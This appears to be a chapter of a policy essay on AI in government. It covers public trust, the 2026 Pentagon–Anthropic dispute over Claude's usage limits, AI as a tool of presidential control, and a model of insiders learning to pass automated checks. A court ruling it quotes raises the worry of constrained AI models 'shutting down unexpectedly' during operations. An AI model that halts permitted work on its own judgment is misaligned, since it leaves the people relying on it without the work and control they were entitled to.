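Reading only about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but people also felt less in control. Mentioning any of the risks lowered trust below the level for human officials. The share of people who scored above the middle of the scale for loss of control rose from 45% with human officials to 82% when they read about dependence. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted less AI in government.

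The experiment measured people's feelings about control, which may not match how much control anybody has. For example, someone may feel comfortable with 500 caseworkers whom no minister can supervise, but uneasy about one scoring rule that a minister has tested and approved. The biggest effects are the least surprising, because people had just read a paragraph about a danger, and no version described the drawbacks of human officials. The second row is more informative, because even a favourable description of AI made people feel that control was being lost.

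Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for the danger that early benefits will encourage governments to use more AI before the public notices the loss of control. If people react to real policies as they did in the survey, the minister who is supposed to be responsible for the decision has an incentive to announce the savings and not mention that the department can no longer do the work without the supplier.

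### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a list of uses forbidden by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a national dispute. The customer was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies first used Claude in November 2024 through Palantir's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department used a special version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the civilian ones. Those terms would still have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. In July 2025 the department signed a further agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and it appears not to have objected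 to the restrictions at that stage.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all but those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

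Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A surveillance search might collect far more than the government intended and accidentally break the law, and an error in autonomous warfare could be very grave. The company accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

The department argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer made the practical case in the America First Policy Institute's response to a later ruling, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool their missions depend on. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’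 in Iran conflict* reported that a Pentagon spokesman also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

Even if the department wanted neither use, accepting the two exceptions would have settled who decides what counts as surveillance or autonomy in a hard case, and both sides cared about that. "Lawful" isn't a precise limit either. American agencies have bought location data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and people could reasonably disagree about whether analysing it with AI is lawful intelligence work, mass surveillance or both.

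On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The government had never before applied that label to an American company.

The courts have split over these measures:

- **Northern California, March and August 2026.** Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, finding that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 27 August she set aside one of the two designations. Her ruling, quoted by Law & Crime, accepted that the department could choose its supplier but called the broad measures "illegal and baseless". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
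- **The appeals court in Washington, DC, September 2026.** By two votes to one, the judges upheld the other designation on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also rejected the claim of retaliation.

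On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse wrote in late November.

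Congress had decided very little of this. The two procurement laws it passed let the government exclude suppliers that pose risks such as spying or sabotage, but they don't address whether the military may use AI to choose targets or to search Americans' records. Lin wrote that this public policy question was not for her court to answer. The appeals court held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Each side's preferred answer therefore took the form of contract terms.

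For about a year, a company's usage policy set limits one would expect to find in legislation. It was a weak substitute because it covered only one supplier's models, the company could change it, and the department could buy from somebody else. The public could neither vote on it nor enforce it. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule has a stronger democratic basis, since he serves an elected president and the Senate confirmed him. But a later secretary can withdraw it with another memo, and until Congress writes something more precise, the executive branch decides the hard cases about its own conduct.

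| Decision and office-holder | Knew | Approved | Can reverse | Must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting Claude Gov's limits, 2025: the defence secretary | Unclear | By general delegation | Yes, by changing supplier | Yes |
| "Any lawful use" in contracts, 2026: the defence secretary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for autonomous weapons and surveillance: Congress | Yes, from the press at the latest | Neither procurement law addresses it | Yes, by law, though the President can veto | Yes, to voters |

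The decision in the second row meets all four conditions of political ownership, which few government decisions about AI do. It still worried many people who usually want politicians to take charge of such decisions.

### AI as a means of control from above

AI might make politicians stronger than the officials they oversee, whereas most theories of bureaucracy treat politicians as the weaker party because they cannot see what officials are doing. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could concentrate power in the American presidency by creating emergencies that justify special powers, letting the government enforce every law against everyone, flooding public debate with official messages, hiding military decisions behind secrecy and technical complexity, and giving the president control over the executive branch itself.

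Many American lawyers believe the Constitution puts the President in charge of the whole executive branch, an idea known as the unitary executive. Rozenshtein thinks practical limits have constrained presidents more than legal ones have. No president can follow what nearly three million employees are doing, and officials can delay an order, misread it or not know what the President wants.

In Rozenshtein's scenario, the White House trains a model on the President's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials must check their proposals with the model before acting. The President could have an "opinion" on wetland permits or organic food labels without having thought about them. To keep the model accurate, staff would regularly show the President a sample of its decisions and correct the model.

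Suppose officials make 20,000 minor decisions a year and decide as the President would have wanted in 80% of them, while an AI model does so in 95%. Using the model reduces the number of mismatches from 4,000 to 1,000. If the White House checks 600 decisions a year, it will find about 30 of those 1,000. The other 970 appear to have the President's authority, although he never saw them and would not have agreed to them. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake in every agency, whereas officials' mistakes tend to vary from office to office.

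Rozenshtein's system would therefore also fail the four conditions. The President would have approved the system but would not know about most of its decisions, and whoever trained the model and chose the samples would have much of the real authority. Power would move out of the agencies, perhaps to a few engineers in the White House.

The law professor Jack Goldsmith doubts that AI will soon predict a president's wishes reliably. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, he gave the example of a second American strike on a boat near Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable and said AI prediction works best for low-profile decisions that no political appointee has time to consider. He settled for the more modest claim that making a president even 10% more powerful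 would matter a great deal, which Goldsmith found much more plausible. Goldsmith added that when officials argue with one another, they learn things that are not in any record of past speeches.

DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting unit, is an early and rather crude example. According to Rozenshtein's lecture, it used Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to mass emails, including one asking what they had achieved that week. Rozenshtein later told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far the project had got. Goldsmith was more interested in how people from the White House went into an agency, extracted information and sent it back, so that the White House could give orders without relying on the agency's own staff.

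Because agencies left DOGE's tools out of their inventories, the President's control grew without Congress learning more. Choosing Llama also removed a possible obstacle, since Meta can't stop anyone from running a copy they already have, whereas Anthropic could refuse to change its terms.

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracies need officials who raise objections, demand reasons and sometimes delay, because this protects people from hasty or tyrannical orders. His example is Albania, whose government announced that an AI system would choose the winner of every supplier contract, worth more than $1 billion a year in total. He thinks corruption may make this defensible, but warns that the system could also make it easier for a governing coalition to shut out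 its rivals. He does not think it would be enough to have "a legion of isolated workers" click to approve an algorithm's decisions.

Ending bureaucratic drift could make it harder for officials to object to unlawful orders, because they rely on the same independence when they object as when they buy an AI tool without asking. Officials don't always use that independence to object, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

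### What a new government inherits

Rules that make AI accountable could also help a government abuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of this in three stages. First, lawmakers establish safeguards. Then, under pressure to modernise, agencies adopt AI together with standard checks that make its decisions reviewable. Finally, a new government inherits the checks, and its leader may want to weaken democracy while appearing to obey the law.

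Some actions in Peterson's model are clearly legal and some clearly illegal, but many are arguable. The checks have to sort the arguable ones into those that pass and those that need attention. If they do so consistently, insiders can learn the dividing line, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface".

Suppose an official wants to refuse a licence to a critic of the government and needs a respectable-sounding reason that will pass a software check. If each wording has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 89%. A human reviewer would become suspicious long before the tenth version. Limiting the official to two attempts lowers the chance to 36%, and reporting repeated attempts to an outside auditor makes trying risky.

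Peterson argues that reforms making decisions both easier to audit and more standardised reduce abuse at first, because they expose obvious violations. Once they have deterred those violations, further reform of the same kind can increase the danger of abuse by making the rules easier for a dishonest insider to learn. Later governments may also find the systems hard to remove. This is theory, without data from any real government, and Peterson explicitly does not recommend giving up audits or standard procedures. But it is a good reason to be careful with designs like Colin McCubbins's policy runner, which would enforce whatever rules the people in charge of it had written.

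### The risk of adopting too slowly

Despite both worries, some people who expect AI to become much more powerful want governments to adopt it faster. Companies, lobbyists and criminals will use the best systems available, and regulators without comparable tools may not be able to follow what they are doing. An agency with no experience of AI also has to rely on what suppliers tell it. Agencies that adopt AI, such as defence departments, may also gain influence over those that don't.

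Waiting could also lead to worse adoption later. An agency that starts now can try a tool in one office, train staff and learn which checks work, while one that starts during a crisis will probably skip the checks. On this view, a politician who blocks every pilot today may have much less choice in a few years.

This argument depends on forecasts and has weak points. Early use may make officials complacent, so that they want to automate more than they can supervise. Preparing tools outside government for a future emergency may not save much time, because agencies would still have to approve them and train people. The American government also looks less hesitant now that the OneGov deals have spread AI tools widely. But having access to a chatbot is different from being able to judge one, and the argument is much stronger for building expertise than for buying licences.

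The case for using more capable AI is strongest for the people who oversee agencies. A parliamentary clerk with a good language model could compare thousands of inventory entries year to year, find the systems that had lost their high-impact label and draft questions about each. Ministers' offices could ask for the same analysis of their own departments. If only agencies have such tools, the gap between what they and politicians know will grow.

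### Guarding against both dangers

The danger that officials escape politicians and the danger that a leader gains too much control over officials arise in different circumstances:

| Circumstance | Favours drift | Favours concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tools | Many offices, each buying its own | A central team that works for the head of government |
| Who can change the rules | Several bodies that must agree | One leader, by memo |
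| The staff | Experts with secure jobs and little supervision | People whom the leader can easily dismiss, or software in their place |
| The supplier | Sets the terms and the updates | Accepts any use, or has released the model for anyone to run |
| The legislature | Can't find out what agencies use | Can't find out what agencies use |

A British ministry with dozens of local purchases is closer to the middle column, and a White House that can dismiss agency heads and issue one rule for every contract is closer to the right-hand one. A government can have both problems at once, as the United States did in 2025 and 2026, when agency staff were trying out chatbots on their own while the White House was trying to tighten its control over agencies.

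Requiring a minister's signature helps against drift but does little against concentration of power, since a leader who wants to misuse a system will sign. A legislature that can see what agencies use helps against both. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress authorise the most capable systems before the executive uses them, create an independent inspector for AI and rebuild its own technical staff. He admits that a president could veto the law, interpret it narrowly or classify the systems as secret. If the leader's own party controls the legislature, its members may not want to look either.

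British accounting officers can ask a minister for a written direction before they carry out a doubtful proposal. The minister can still insist, but has to do so openly. A similar rule for high-impact AI systems could be a smaller remedy for both dangers. To limit drift, the responsible official would have to tell the minister before a new use, an update or a changed setting significantly affected the public. To limit concentration, an official whom the minister ordered to remove a safeguard could ask for the order in writing and send a copy to the legislature's auditor.

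Such a rule would not have stopped Robodebt if the officials who understood the scheme had still chosen to hide its legal problems. It also wouldn't help much if ministers could dismiss anyone who asked for a direction. Detailed logs should go to the auditor, who could also watch for the repeated attempts that worry Peterson. The public should see the results and the written directions.

The remedy also depends on a person being between the order and its effect. An AI agent that suspends payments won't require a written order unless somebody has built it to, and a government that controls the software could remove that feature. Departments that replace their caseworkers with AI agents may therefore need to keep some officials with secure jobs and the power to stop the system, even if the agents make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did.
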